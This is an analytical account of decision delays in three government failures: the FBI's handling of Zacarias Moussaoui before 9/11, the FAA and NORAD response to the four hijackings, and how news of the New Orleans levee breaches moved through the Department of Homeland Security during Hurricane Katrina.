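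Headquarters consulted four FBI lawyers between August 22 and 28, and all of them thought the evidence was too weak for a FISA warrant. But Martin briefed them orally and gave none of them Samit's report. One was on his way to another meeting when he was briefed. Another, Susan, did not know that two colleagues had already given their opinions. She remembered asking, five days after Robin had printed the Phoenix memo, whether the FBI knew of anyone sending people to the United States for flight training, and being told no. Martin did not remember the question, and Robin said Susan had never raised the subject. Susan and one other lawyer said they would have raised the case with the Justice Department if they had seen the memo. Marion Bowman, who headed the legal unit, said it would not have changed his advice.

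Bowman made the final decision against a FISA application on August 28. Asking for a criminal warrant could no longer harm that application, so the agents could have gone back to the prosecutors, but nobody suggested it. "I never thought about it," Samit told the investigators. Instead, the agents arranged to deport Moussaoui to France, where the police could search his belongings. They were still finalising the plans on September 11. The FBI obtained a criminal warrant that day, after the attacks.

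### What the CIA director knew

George Tenet, the CIA's director, heard about the case on August 23, in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". His staff told him about the 747, the cash and Moussaoui's wish to fly a simulated route from London to New York. Tenet told the 9/11 Commission that he had seen no connection to al Qaeda. He regarded it as the FBI's case and did not discuss it with anyone at the FBI or the White House.

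The Commission found no evidence that anyone had briefed the FBI's acting director. Michael Rolince, who ran the bureau's international terrorism section, had heard only that Minneapolis might call him to complain, and the acting head of the Minneapolis office never called him.

Evidence linking Moussaoui to al Qaeda did exist. On September 13 the British government passed on new intelligence that he had attended an al Qaeda training camp. The FBI had asked Britain about him on August 21, but British officials had not treated the request as a priority. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist already cooperating with American investigators, also recognised Moussaoui from the camps, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks. The Commission believed that either piece of evidence would have ended the dispute.

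### Why a reviewer asks for more than the law does

A reviewer who has to answer for rejected applications has a reason to hold back cases that a court might well approve. Suppose an approval earns the reviewer one point of credit and a rejection takes away four. Forwarding an application then gains points on average only if the chance of approval is above 80 percent. The reviewer would hold back one with a 60 percent chance, even though it may meet the legal standard. Reviewers usually face no penalty for holding an application back, because few people hear about it and most suspects never carry out an attack.

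The FISA Court's ban on one agent had shown that these penalties were real at the FBI. A Minneapolis manager said that the Justice Department lawyers who took applications to the court wanted only "slam dunks". An application passed through several reviewers, and each had to guess what the next would accept, so each review could add more caution. The court never saw the borderline cases, so it could not tell anyone that they would have passed. The FBI also could never name a new group if it relied only on those it had named before.

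Martin and Don attributed their decisions to the evidence, not to fear of the court, so this account of their motives is partly inference. But according to Gary's notes, Martin also said that a year or so earlier "we could have rammed this through". Martin did not remember the remark, but thought he would have meant the months after the *Cole* bombing, when a crisis made warrants easier to get. The legal standard had not changed since then.

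A shortage of staff added to the delay. Bovard (2003) quotes a Senate Judiciary report that blamed long delays on the limited resources the FBI and the Justice Department had given to FISA work.

### Whether the evidence was too thin

Headquarters had a serious defence. Don said that Minneapolis had a "belief" about a hijacking but not enough evidence, and Martin spoke of "gut feelings". The French information came from an acquaintance of the dead recruit. The FBI regarded Khattab as a commander in a civil war who took no orders from bin Laden. Don also argued that a man in custody could not be about to commit a crime, but this overlooked any accomplices, whom a search might have helped to identify.

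In May 2002 Rowley wrote to the FBI's director that probable cause for a FISA warrant had been "clear" and accused headquarters of deliberately obstructing her colleagues. The inspector general found that probable cause was not clear and that there had been no intentional misconduct, but criticised headquarters' conservatism about FISA, the legal review and the failure to reconsider a criminal warrant. *Recommendations and Conclusions*, the last chapter of the inspector general's review, says the FBI "failed to use the FISA statute fully". Bovard quotes Eleanor Hill, who directed the staff of the congressional Joint Inquiry, as saying more bluntly that headquarters had given the field office "the wrong advice".

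The inspector general's judgement seems fair. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether Moussaoui was an agent of a foreign power, but that was a question for a judge, and after August 28 a refusal would have done the FBI very little harm. Whether a search would have stopped the attacks is less certain. Moussaoui had received money from Ramzi Binalshibh, who was in contact with the plot's organiser, but the Commission thought tracing the connection would have required quick help from Germany. It also thought publicity about the arrest might have derailed the plot.

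### What changed afterwards

Congress began to lower the wall within weeks of the attacks. Officials had required foreign intelligence to be the main purpose of a FISA search. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 required only that it be "a significant purpose", and allowed intelligence agents to coordinate with criminal investigators. The Justice Department issued new sharing procedures in March 2002. The FISA Court tried to keep part of the separation, but an appeals court overruled it that November. The appeal judges also concluded that the 1978 act had never barred the government from using foreign intelligence to prosecute terrorists, which meant that much of the wall had rested on a misreading. Within the FBI, Rolince ordered that leads in his section go to supervisors as well as analysts, according to the inspector general.

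The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 created a director of national intelligence to oversee the agencies. It also gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, which President Bush had set up by executive order that August. Analysts from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies work together there and can search many of one another's records. The same law closed the loophole Gary had asked about by extending FISA to foreigners who prepare for terrorism without a known group. Officials later told Congress that they had never used this power, and it lapsed in 2020.

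Two attacks in 2009 suggest that information was moving more freely by then, but that agencies still struggled to act on it. That January, FBI agents in San Diego found e-mails from an army psychiatrist, Nidal Hasan, to a radical preacher and passed them to the Washington field office. An investigator there did not look into Hasan until late May, spent about four hours on him and decided that he was not a threat. The San Diego agents thought this inadequate but treated the matter as Washington's responsibility. In November, Hasan shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas.

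That same month, a banker in Nigeria warned the American embassy there that his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, had come under the influence of extremists in Yemen. The warning reached the National Counterterrorism Center, and other agencies held further clues, but nobody put them together or stopped him from flying. On December 25 he tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, but the bomb failed to detonate properly. President Barack Obama said the government had the intelligence it needed but failed to integrate and understand it.

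## The morning of September 11: the aviation authority and the air defences

On the morning of the attacks, officials had minutes to act. Hijackers seized the first of the four planes, American Airlines Flight 11, at about 8:14, and the last plane crashed at 10:03. The FAA's controllers could see that something was wrong, but the fighters were under NORAD's command.

NORAD's Northeast Air Defense Sector, in Rome, New York, covered the airspace of all four flights. It had four armed fighters ready to take off, two at Otis air base on Cape Cod and two at Langley in Virginia. NORAD had 26 such alert sites at the height of the Cold War, but by 2001 it had seven in the whole country. The sector answered to a regional headquarters in Florida, which answered to NORAD's headquarters in Colorado.

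### The four flights

The 9/11 Commission worked out the times below from radar data and from recordings of radio and telephone calls.

| Flight | Controllers suspect a hijacking | Air defence sector hears | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46, World Trade Center, North Tower | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03, World Trade Center, South Tower | None |
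| American 77 | 9:21 | 9:34, but only that the plane was missing | 9:37, Pentagon | None of a hijacking |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03, field in Pennsylvania | None; the call came 4 minutes after the crash |

The New York controller responsible for United 175 was also searching for American 11 and took about four minutes to notice that United 175's transponder code had changed. At about 8:55 a manager tried to tell the FAA's regional managers about a second hijacking. They were discussing a hijacked plane, presumably American 11, and refused to be disturbed.

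Controllers in Indianapolis lost contact with American 77 at 8:56. They did not know about the other hijackings, so they assumed it had crashed and asked an Air Force rescue unit and the West Virginia police to look for wreckage. The plane had turned back towards Washington. Gaps in radar coverage and the way the software processed the signals kept it off their screens for eight minutes, and when it reappeared they were looking in the wrong direction. Indianapolis reported the loss of contact to its regional office at 9:09, and the office told FAA headquarters 15 minutes later.

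At 9:21 the FAA's Boston centre told the air defence sector that, according to headquarters, American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington. The plane had already crashed, and the Commission could not find the source of the mistake. The sector launched the Langley fighters in response, but the order did not give the target's location. The pilots followed a standard departure plan east over the ocean and were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. The sector had learned that American 77 was missing only because it called the FAA's Washington centre to ask about American 11.

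### A protocol for a different kind of hijacking

The protocol that sent requests for fighters through FAA headquarters and the Pentagon rested on three assumptions, and all of them proved wrong.

The planners expected the plane to stay visible, with its transponder set to the hijack code. The hijackers turned off the transponder on three of the planes and changed the code on United 175. Without a transponder signal, radar shows only an unlabelled blip. As the Otis fighters prepared to launch, the officer directing them complained that he did not know where to send them.

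The planners also assumed that each office would have time to do its part. American 11 crashed 22 minutes after its controller realised it had been hijacked. FAA headquarters knew of the hijacking by 8:32 and started to follow the protocol, but never asked the Pentagon for an escort.

The last assumption was that the hijackers would want to land and negotiate. The most recent hijacking that FAA controllers and the military had handled together was in 1993, when a man diverted a Lufthansa flight to New York. It ended peacefully after 11 hours. An escort that only watched the plane was enough for a hijacking like that. NORAD had practised against terrorists using aircraft as weapons, but its planners assumed that such a plane would come from abroad, giving them time to identify it.

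Senior FAA officials disagreed about who was supposed to call the military. At the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), Monte Belger, the agency's former acting deputy administrator, testified that it was the job of a hijack coordinator at headquarters. Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the FAA's command centre in Herndon, had understood that the regional centre handling the flight would do it. Belger insisted that the security and air traffic staff had known what to do. But Zinser (2006), the Transportation Department's acting inspector general, found in *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral* that the FAA had five separate procedures for passing such information to the military.

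### Boston makes the call, Cleveland asks permission

Boston's managers reported American 11 to their superiors, as the protocol required. At 8:34 they also began trying to reach the military themselves, first through an FAA facility on Cape Cod and then at a former alert base in Atlantic City. They got through to the air defence sector just before 8:38. The person who answered asked whether this was real or an exercise, because NORAD had a large exercise scheduled that day. The Commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because more staff were on duty.

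Colonel Robert Marr, the sector's battle commander, ordered the Otis pilots to get ready and telephoned Major General Larry Arnold in Florida for permission to launch. Arnold remembered telling him to go ahead and saying they would "get authorities later".

Boston's shortcut gained at least 20 minutes, because the Pentagon's command center learned of the hijacking only at about 9:00, when one of its officers called the FAA. Even so, Boston's call came too late to save either tower. The Otis fighters took off at 8:53 and flew to military airspace off Long Island, where they circled until 9:13 because nobody had a target for them. They reached Manhattan at 9:25.

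When hijackers seized United 93, the Cleveland centre, like Boston, thought of contacting the military directly. Controllers heard screaming on the radio at 9:28, and at 9:32 they heard a man say there was a bomb on board. FAA headquarters knew by 9:34. At 9:36 Cleveland asked Herndon whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to ring a nearby base itself. Herndon replied that people much higher up had to make that decision and were working on it.

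Thirteen minutes later, Herndon asked headquarters whether to think about launching fighters. "Oh, God, I don't know," the person at headquarters answered, adding that everybody had just left the room. At 9:53 headquarters told Herndon that Belger and a colleague were discussing this. Neither man could remember the conversation, and Belger later said he did not believe it had happened. However, a recording captured the headquarters employee describing it at the time.

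United 93 crashed ten minutes later, after its passengers fought the hijackers for control. Nobody at FAA headquarters asked the military for help with the flight, and the military liaison at the FAA's Cleveland centre did not call the air defence sector until 10:07.

The two headquarters also failed to reach each other by conference call. The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up a separate call that morning. The Pentagon's call began at 9:29, but the FAA did not join until 10:17 because of equipment problems and trouble finding secure telephone numbers. The FAA employee who joined had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions.

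### The order to shoot

Vice President Dick Cheney reached the conference room in the White House's underground shelter shortly before 10:00. He said that he then called President Bush, who was aboard Air Force One, and that Bush agreed to let fighters shoot at planes that would not divert. Bush also remembered such a conversation. The Commission found no record of the call, although the logs were incomplete. Two people taking notes near Cheney did not mention it.

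Between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked plane was 80 miles away and asked for permission to engage it. Cheney said yes immediately, and again a few minutes later when the aide put the distance at 60 miles. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, had heard no earlier discussion with the president and suggested checking with him. Bush confirmed the order in a call that began at 10:18. The plane was United 93, which had already crashed. The Secret Service was passing on reports from the FAA, which may have been watching the plane's projected path on a display.

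An officer at the White House relayed the authorisation to the Pentagon's conference call between 10:14 and 10:19. At 10:31, 16 to 21 minutes after Cheney gave it, Arnold had his staff send it to the sector by instant message. The sector did not pass it to the pilots. Marr told the Commission that he held it back because he was unaware of its ramifications. The two officers responsible for directing the fighters did not know how the pilots should carry it out.

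Their confusion is understandable, because the message allowed them to shoot down "tracks of interest" that did not respond but did not specify which planes these were or who would make the final decision. Twenty minutes earlier, the sector had told the Langley pilots over Washington that they were not cleared to shoot. Nobody had told those pilots that the threat came from hijacked airliners, and their leader thought a Russian cruise missile might have hit the Pentagon. The only instruction they received was to identify a plane's type and tail number.

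The normal chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defense. Donald Rumsfeld, who held that post, might have turned the authorisation into clear rules, but he had gone to the Pentagon's car park to help with the rescue and joined the conference call only shortly before 10:30. At 10:39 he asked Cheney whether the pilots had the instruction. Cheney said they did, and that he understood they had already shot down two planes, but neither was true. The Pentagon did not circulate written rules until after 1 p.m.

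Pilots from an Air National Guard wing at Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington, did receive authority to shoot. A Secret Service agent, with a telephone at each ear, relayed instructions from the White House to the wing's commander. From 10:42 the pilots took off "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot, so they flew under different rules from the other fighters over Washington. Bush and Cheney told the Commission that they had not known about the Andrews fighters, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew either.

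The sector's hesitation may have prevented a tragedy. At about 10:30 the shelter received a report of another hijacked plane only five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorised fighters to shoot it down. The aircraft was a medical helicopter. The sector had also ordered fighters to intercept Delta Flight 1989, which Boston had wrongly suspected was a fifth hijacking.

NORAD officials maintained that they would have stopped United 93 if the passengers had not. The Commission doubted this, with good reason. It estimated that the plane would probably have reached Washington before 10:23, at least eight minutes before the sector received authority to shoot.

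### Clearing the sky

Sliney had started as national operations manager that morning. At 9:25 his command centre ordered a stop to all take-offs nationwide, while executives at FAA headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. At 9:42 the staff learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and Sliney ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given such an order. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

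Sliney told the 9/11 Commission that he believed he had the authority because he was responsible for running the airspace safely. He credited the idea of landing everyone to the supervisors and specialists around him. Belger agreed that the command centre had the authority, and pointed out that it stopped take-offs at particular airports every day.

Boston and New York had already halted their own departures by about 9:05, which helped because the national order extended a measure the staff knew how to carry out. Grounding planes unnecessarily would have stranded passengers and cost the airlines money, while shooting one down by mistake would have killed everyone on board. Advance authority is therefore much easier to justify for decisions like grounding planes than for decisions like shooting one down.

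Soon after the second crash, Boston asked Herndon to warn pilots nationwide to secure their cockpits, but the Commission found no evidence that Herndon did so. Sliney testified that the request never reached him. A colleague was answering his desk telephone so that he could concentrate on operations. United Airlines sent its own warning, which reached Flight 93 at 9:24, four minutes before the hijackers attacked.

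### Wrong times in the official accounts

In May 2003 NORAD officials testified that the FAA had reported the hijacking of United 93 at 9:16 and of American 77 at 9:24. That would have given the military 47 minutes to stop United 93 and 14 to stop American 77. But United 93 was still flying normally at 9:16, and the 9:24 entry in the sector's log gave the tail number of American 11, which had already crashed.

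The FAA had made the same mistake about American 77. Zinser found that an executive compiling a chronology in September 2001 had not checked the tail number. The error later appeared on the agency's website and in its written evidence to the Commission. Zinser found no evidence that FAA officials had knowingly given false times, but he thought their explanation for leaving out the time of the United 93 call was unreasonable. His investigation did not cover NORAD's officers, whom the Defense Department's inspector general examined separately.

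The Commission corrected the times mainly by listening to the tapes. The corrected times showed that the failure to call the fighters was a bigger problem than their speed. The earlier accounts had suggested that the fighters were too slow. There is less evidence about why headquarters didn't call, partly because the FAA did not record the telephone lines in its Washington operations centre before the attacks.

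By the next day the FAA had instructed its regional centres to report hijackings directly to NORAD. It also set up a permanently open telephone line linking air traffic control, the military and other agencies. These changes shortened the reporting route but did not settle who could ask for fighters. In 2004 Sliney, by then a manager in New York, reported an unidentified plane approaching the city. NORAD asked whether he was requesting military intervention, and he did not know whether he was allowed to. He found out several minutes later that he was, but by then the plane, which was on a civilian photography flight, had passed Manhattan.

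### The lags on the first and last flights

| Lag | American 11 | United 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Almost none: the pilots stop responding at 8:14 | Under a minute: controllers hear screaming at 9:28 |
| Recognition | 11 minutes: the controller hears a hijacker at 8:25 | 4 minutes: the controller hears the bomb threat at 9:32 |
| Escalation | 13 minutes: Boston reaches the air defence sector at 8:38 | 2 minutes: FAA headquarters hears by 9:34 |
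| Authorisation | 8 minutes: the sector launches the fighters at 8:46 | 29 minutes: no decision before the crash at 10:03 |
| Delivery | 39 minutes: the fighters reach Manhattan at 9:25 | None: no fighters sent |

The longest delay in responding to American 77 was in recognising that it might have been hijacked, which took about 25 minutes after its signal was lost. Authorising the shoot-down order took only moments, but the order never reached the Langley pilots.

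## Hurricane Katrina: what officials knew and when they accepted it

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on the morning of Monday, August 29, 2005, "when and where forecasters said it would", as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs put it. Levees in New Orleans began to fail that morning, and most of the city flooded. Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, went to bed that night believing that they had held. (All times are New Orleans times, an hour behind Washington.)

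### The forecasts and Hurricane Pam

New Orleans is shaped like a bowl, so it relies on levees to keep water out and pumps to remove whatever gets in. Engineers had designed the levees to withstand roughly a Category 3 hurricane, on a scale that runs to 5.

By the afternoon of Friday, August 26, forecasters expected Katrina to hit New Orleans. On Saturday the National Weather Service predicted a Category 4 or 5 strike, and President Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana. Michael Lowder, FEMA's deputy director of response, wrote that day that if this was "the New Orleans scenario", the agency was "already way behind". Max Mayfield of the National Hurricane Center called the governors of the threatened states, something he had done only once before in 33 years, according to *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate's report. On Sunday Department of Homeland Security analysts warned that a storm this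 strong would probably cause severe flooding or breach the levees, leaving the city under water for weeks or months, and the White House had their warning before the storm arrived.

Officials had also rehearsed this disaster in 2004, when FEMA ran an exercise around an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. The exercise predicted that water up to 20 feet deep would cover 75 percent of New Orleans and that 60,000 people would die. Katrina killed far fewer people, partly because the worst of the storm passed about 15 miles to the east. The Senate counted more than 1,500 deaths, and BTW Media reports that a 2023 government revision put the toll at 1,392.

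The Hurricane Pam exercise did not produce a finished plan. One gap was how to get survivors out of a flooded city. The Select Bipartisan Committee found that FEMA's teams started planning to evacuate the Superdome, the stadium where thousands were sheltering, only on Tuesday evening. Another gap was how to track events. The department's round-the-clock Homeland Security Operations Center in Washington included representatives of about 45 agencies, but neither its director, Matthew Broderick, nor anyone acting for him had taken part in Pam. He told Senate investigators that "there was no plan developed" for monitoring Katrina, although the department made such plans for the Super Bowl.

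### Monday morning: breach or overtopping

Water can get past a levee by flowing over the top or through a breach. Overtopping stops when the water outside falls, and pumps may then clear the flood, but water keeps flowing through a breach until the level in the city matches the level outside. A large breach therefore meant that everyone left in New Orleans would have to be evacuated.

At 8:14 a.m. the Weather Service's New Orleans office reported a breach on the Industrial Canal, in the east of the city. The service's parent agency had a desk in the operations center, but Senate investigators found no evidence that anyone there had seen the report. Broderick suggested that his staff might have missed it because it came from a local office, and he did not know whether anyone was assigned to monitor local offices.

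A member of FEMA's team at the National Hurricane Center also reported, in e-mails sent between 8:36 and 9:19, that the levee had failed. FEMA does not appear to have passed this on to the operations center.

The center had other sources. At 9 a.m. Louis Dabdoub, an adviser the department had stationed in New Orleans, e-mailed that people were trapped in attics and the flooding was getting worse "every minute". At 10:41 the center received a summary from the Transportation Security Administration, another part of the department, which mentioned a broken levee on the Industrial Canal. Broderick and his deputy later said they had not known about either message. At 10:13 White House staff wrote their own report, which described a levee as "reportedly" breached, with six to eight feet of water in the Ninth Ward, a district beside the canal. They do not appear to have sent it to the operations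 center.

Officials had difficulty checking these reports. The emergency call centers in New Orleans and neighbouring St. Bernard Parish had closed, and their staff had left. The local boards responsible for the levees had no warning system, and inspectors could not easily reach the damage. That evening, a Coast Guard plane over the city still could not relay calls to Baton Rouge, where the state and FEMA had their command posts, although it could reach almost any other telephone in the country.

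At about 11 a.m. two contradictory accounts reached Washington. One came from Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA press officer and the agency's only employee in New Orleans. According to his testimony in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans* (2006), he was in the city's emergency center when somebody reported a "very bad" break in the levee on the 17th Street Canal, on the western edge of the city, and gave its location and size. Bahamonde called FEMA headquarters, where his colleagues reacted with "shock and disbelief".

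Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, gave the other account during a video conference with federal officials, including Chertoff. When Joe Hagin, the White House deputy chief of staff, asked about the levees, Blanco said that water might be coming over them in places, but "we have not breached the levee at this point in time." She added that this could change. Nobody from New Orleans appears to have been on the call, although an officer from the operations center was listening.

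### The five o'clock report

The operations center received more reports of breaches during the afternoon. The Coast Guard sent one at 12:51, and a 4 p.m. report from the Weather Service's regional headquarters listed breaches on both canals.

At 5 p.m. the center sent its twice-daily situation report to the department's leaders and the White House. According to the report, "preliminary reports indicate the levees in New Orleans have not been breached", although an assessment was still pending. It was the last report Chertoff received that day.

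*Lack of Situational Awareness*, a chapter of the Senate's report, identified only one source for the claim that the levees had held, Blanco's qualified answer. The center's timetable may have helped keep her answer in use for so long. FEMA had to submit its material three hours before each situation report, and its staff had an internal deadline two hours before that. For the 5 p.m. report, the internal deadline was noon, about an hour after Blanco spoke, so FEMA's material was at least five hours old when the report came out.

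### The view from the helicopter

At about 5 p.m. Bahamonde went to meet a Coast Guard helicopter. On two flights he saw the broken levee and estimated that 80 percent of the city was under water. He landed at about 7 p.m. and called FEMA's director, Michael Brown, who was in Baton Rouge. Brown thanked him and said he would call the White House. When Bahamonde tried to arrange a conference call to alert other FEMA offices, a colleague called back to ask how sure he was, because there had been some "pushback". He replied that he had never been so sure of anything in his life.

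Brown did not call Chertoff, his superior. He told senators that a call "would have wasted my time" because he thought he could get things done faster through the White House. He also testified that on Monday, probably in the afternoon, he had told Hagin or Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, about the breach. White House officials would not confirm his accounts of his calls.

At 9:30 p.m. the operations center e-mailed senior officials a summary of what Bahamonde had seen on his flight, including a quarter-mile breach and bodies in the water. Chertoff did not use e-mail. His deputy and his chief of staff both received messages about the flight that evening, but neither remembered seeing them that night. Chertoff later criticised a FEMA official for e-mailing the deputy about the flight instead of alerting the operations center, which could have reached Chertoff or the deputy by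 telephone at any hour. But the center had sent its summary 35 minutes before that e-mail, and nobody there had telephoned either of them.

The White House Situation Room received the summary shortly after 11 p.m. Ken Rapuano, the deputy homeland security adviser, told the Select Bipartisan Committee that officials still did not regard the breach as confirmed. An earlier report from the Army Corps of Engineers had not confirmed it, he said, and "this was just Marty's observation". Officials accepted the breach as confirmed at about 5:30 a.m. on Tuesday, after the center's next situation report. Floodwater had already reached the Superdome at about 4 a.m. The situation report contained no new evidence about the breaches, because its description of them was copied word for word from the Weather Service's 4 p.m. report, by then 13 hours old. The White House had therefore waited overnight for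 a confirmation based on old information.

### Why the operations director waited

Broderick was a retired Marine Corps general who had spent much of his 30-year career in charge of operations centers. In *Statement of Brigadier General Matthew Broderick* (2006), he explained that his staff should not spread rumours or react to unconfirmed reports, which were "almost invariably lacking or incomplete". His policy was to confirm reports before escalating them, which is useful in a center that receives hundreds of messages.

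At a Senate hearing in February 2006, whose transcript is also titled *Hurricane Katrina*, Broderick gave more specific reasons. He said that hurricanes always cause some flooding, and that he could not tell whether the levees had broken or water was only spilling over them, whether the Corps of Engineers could quickly plug a breach, or whether the city's pumps were coping. He relied on Brown for information, but Brown had made clear that he did not want the department to interfere. When Broderick called a senior FEMA official on Monday to ask what was happening, the official told him that FEMA reported once in the morning and once in the evening. Broderick also remembered seeing people on television that evening drinking beer in the French Quarter, which suggested to him that the flooding was limited, although the French Quarter is on higher ground.

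Broderick said the failure to inform the department's leaders was "my fault". Facing South's *Katrina* (2006) explains the failure by saying that he seemed obsessed with not appearing "hysterical".

His questions were sensible, but some of the answers were available that evening. At 6:35 p.m. his own center reported a breach on the 17th Street Canal and two pumping stations out of action. An hour later the Corps of Engineers reported that none of the pumping stations in the city or neighbouring Jefferson Parish were working. When investigators showed Broderick the 6:35 report, he said it would not have "gotten me excited", because the 5 p.m. report, which was mistaken, had mentioned no breaches.

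The Senate investigators also rejected the defence that the reports conflicted. They found that the reports disagreed about how bad the flooding was but agreed that there was a catastrophe. They called the omission of the breaches from the 5 p.m. report "inexcusable". The department had refused to hand over e-mails from the center's individual desks, so the investigators could not see everything that arrived. The Select Bipartisan Committee concluded that the White House had plenty of information but failed to resolve the contradictions in it.

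These verdicts seem right, mainly because Broderick could have telephoned Chertoff on Monday to say that several agencies were reporting a breach and that nobody had yet verified it. The call would have done little harm if the reports had been wrong. Instead, he kept looking for confirmation even after he understood the danger. He came to work at about 5 a.m. on Tuesday, read the overnight reports and realised he was dealing with a catastrophe. But he wanted "a few hours to get some ground truth" before alerting Robert Stephan, who ran the group that coordinated federal agencies in a crisis and who heard at 10:30 a.m. Senator Mark Dayton pointed out that Broderick could have learned the truth by turning on CNN.

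Rapuano argued that confirming the breach earlier would not have changed anything, because nobody could have repaired the levees overnight and rescuers were already at work. The House committee answered that a breach meant many more people would need evacuating. On Tuesday, a FEMA official at the Superdome saw the water arriving and made the first federal decision to order buses.

### Rumours of violence

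Unverified reports can also cause delay when officials believe them. In the days after the storm, journalists and city officials repeated stories of murder and rape among the people sheltering in the Superdome and the convention center. Looting did happen, but few of the worst stories proved true. Some of the reported gunfire came from stranded residents trying to signal helicopter crews.

On Wednesday night an MSNBC reporter described "absolute chaos" and carjackings at the convention center, but said her team had not gone there because people had told them it was unsafe. Fear of violence had made the stories harder to check. FEMA withdrew search-and-rescue teams for security reasons, although other agencies kept working, and Stephan told senators that the security situation had significantly impeded the rescue effort. The delay caused by rumours is hard to separate from that caused by real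 crime.

Officials were much slower to believe that people at the convention center needed help. A National Guard patrol found about 15,000 people there on Wednesday. On Thursday afternoon, when a radio interviewer asked Chertoff about them, he suggested that the report might be "a rumor". Broderick's staff had first confused the building with the Superdome. Broderick then sent an official to look, and the official reported that about a thousand people were there and had food and water. Broderick sent him back on Friday, and only then learned that thousands were stranded.

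How much proof officials need before acting on a report should depend on the action. Pulling rescuers out leaves people in danger, so the stories of violence were worth checking first. Telling a superior about a possible breach, or sending water to a crowd that may be smaller than reported, does little harm if the report is wrong.

### Where the time went

The table follows the news of the levee failures through the Department of Homeland Security.

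| Lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A levee on the Industrial Canal fails early on Monday, August 29 | The Weather Service reports the breach, 8:14 a.m. | A few hours at most |
| Recognition | The Weather Service's report, 8:14 a.m. | Broderick realises that this is a catastrophe, about 5 a.m. on Tuesday | About 21 hours |
| Escalation | Broderick's realisation, about 5 a.m. | Stephan hears of the breaches, 10:30 a.m. | 5½ hours |

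The White House accepted that a levee had breached about 19 hours after its own staff reported it at 10:13 on Monday morning. Bahamonde, FEMA's witness in New Orleans, understood the scale of the disaster by 7 p.m. that day, and the news took about 15 hours to reach Stephan in Washington.

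## Hurricane Katrina: requests, approvals and command

By Tuesday, August 30, the day after the storm, federal officials knew that New Orleans was flooded. Buses did not reach the Superdome in large numbers until Thursday morning. Officials spent much of the intervening time waiting for requests and approvals, and they disagreed about who was in charge.

### How help moves under the Stafford Act

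The Stafford Act, the 1988 law that governs most federal disaster aid, treats a disaster as a local problem first. A city uses its own police, boats and buses, and turns to the state when they run out. If the state cannot cope, the governor asks the president to declare an emergency or a major disaster. The declaration lets FEMA spend federal money, but the state normally still has to say what it needs. FEMA owns little of the equipment, so it often passes the request to another department through a mission assignment, an order that sets out the task and commits FEMA to paying for it.

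A request-driven response has advantages. State officials usually know better than Washington which roads are open, and a single channel for requests shows who has already asked for what. In Louisiana, people ignored that channel. *Failures in National Response Plan*, a chapter of the Senate's report, quotes William Lokey, FEMA's senior coordinator in the state, as saying that people were "asking everybody for everything", which left both duplication and gaps.

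The weakness of relying on requests is that the people in the worst trouble have to know what they need and be able to ask for it. William Carwile, Lokey's counterpart in Mississippi, said it was hard to build a response from the bottom up "if there is no bottom". Officials can also mistake a lack of requests for a lack of need. On the Sunday before the storm, Michael Brown, FEMA's director, asked Louisiana's Colonel Jeff Smith whether the state had any unmet needs, and Smith said no. Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, later cited such assurances in his defence.

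President Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana two days before the storm arrived. A president had declared emergencies before a storm's arrival only once in the previous 15 years, according to *Federal Preparations*, another chapter of the Senate's report. Mission assignments were slower than the declaration. On Friday an official at the Army Corps of Engineers complained that FEMA's office for Alabama and Mississippi was reluctant to issue them, although "the trigger needed to be pulled already". After the storm, the Interior Department gave FEMA a list of equipment and staff that it could send immediately. FEMA appears to have mismanaged such offers, according to UPR's *Documents Reveal FEMA Mistakes During Katrina* (2006).

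### The exception for catastrophes

The National Response Plan, the federal government's guide to handling emergencies, took full effect in April 2005. Its Catastrophic Incident Annex let the secretary of homeland security switch from a "pull" system, in which federal agencies wait for requests, to a "push" system, in which they immediately send help towards the disaster. Agencies still had to notify the state, but consultation was not supposed to delay them. Secretary Chertoff never activated the annex.

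He said the annex was meant for events with little or no notice, when there is no time to plan with the state. Forecasters had seen Katrina coming for days, so he thought the normal process should apply. A draft supplement to the annex gave him some support, because it referred to "no-notice" and "short-notice" events. But *Failures in National Response Plan* points out that the annex itself had no such limit, and that the draft did not define either term and specifically mentioned hurricanes. David Walker, who ran Congress's audit agency, told senators that being less proactive about a known disaster "just defies common sense". Walker was right, since the warning gave officials more time to send help.

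The supplement was also unfinished. It listed, hour by hour, what each agency would send once the secretary gave the order. It was 99 percent complete by late 2004, but the Defense Department withheld approval because of a disagreement over who would pay for some medical care in an emergency. The departments settled the dispute around September 6, eight days after the storm.

Hardly anyone seems to have considered using the annex. On Saturday, August 27, a former White House planner who had worked on the supplement asked a FEMA official by e-mail whether there was any talk of activating it, since "this might be the time". The official replied that he had heard of none.

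Activating the annex might have made only a modest difference. It created no new legal powers, and agencies had not practised using it. Federal officials could already offer help in a catastrophe without a request, and the Defense Department began sending forces on Tuesday without waiting for one. The main effect of activation would have been to make clear to every other department that it could do the same.

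### Five hundred buses

Chertoff told the Senate committee that "the biggest failure was not getting the buses in". According to *Post-Landfall Evacuation*, a chapter of the Senate's report, federal, state and local planners had already agreed at a workshop in July 2005 that New Orleans would need at least 600 buses and 1,200 drivers after a major hurricane. They also knew that buses from around the country would take at least 72 hours to arrive.

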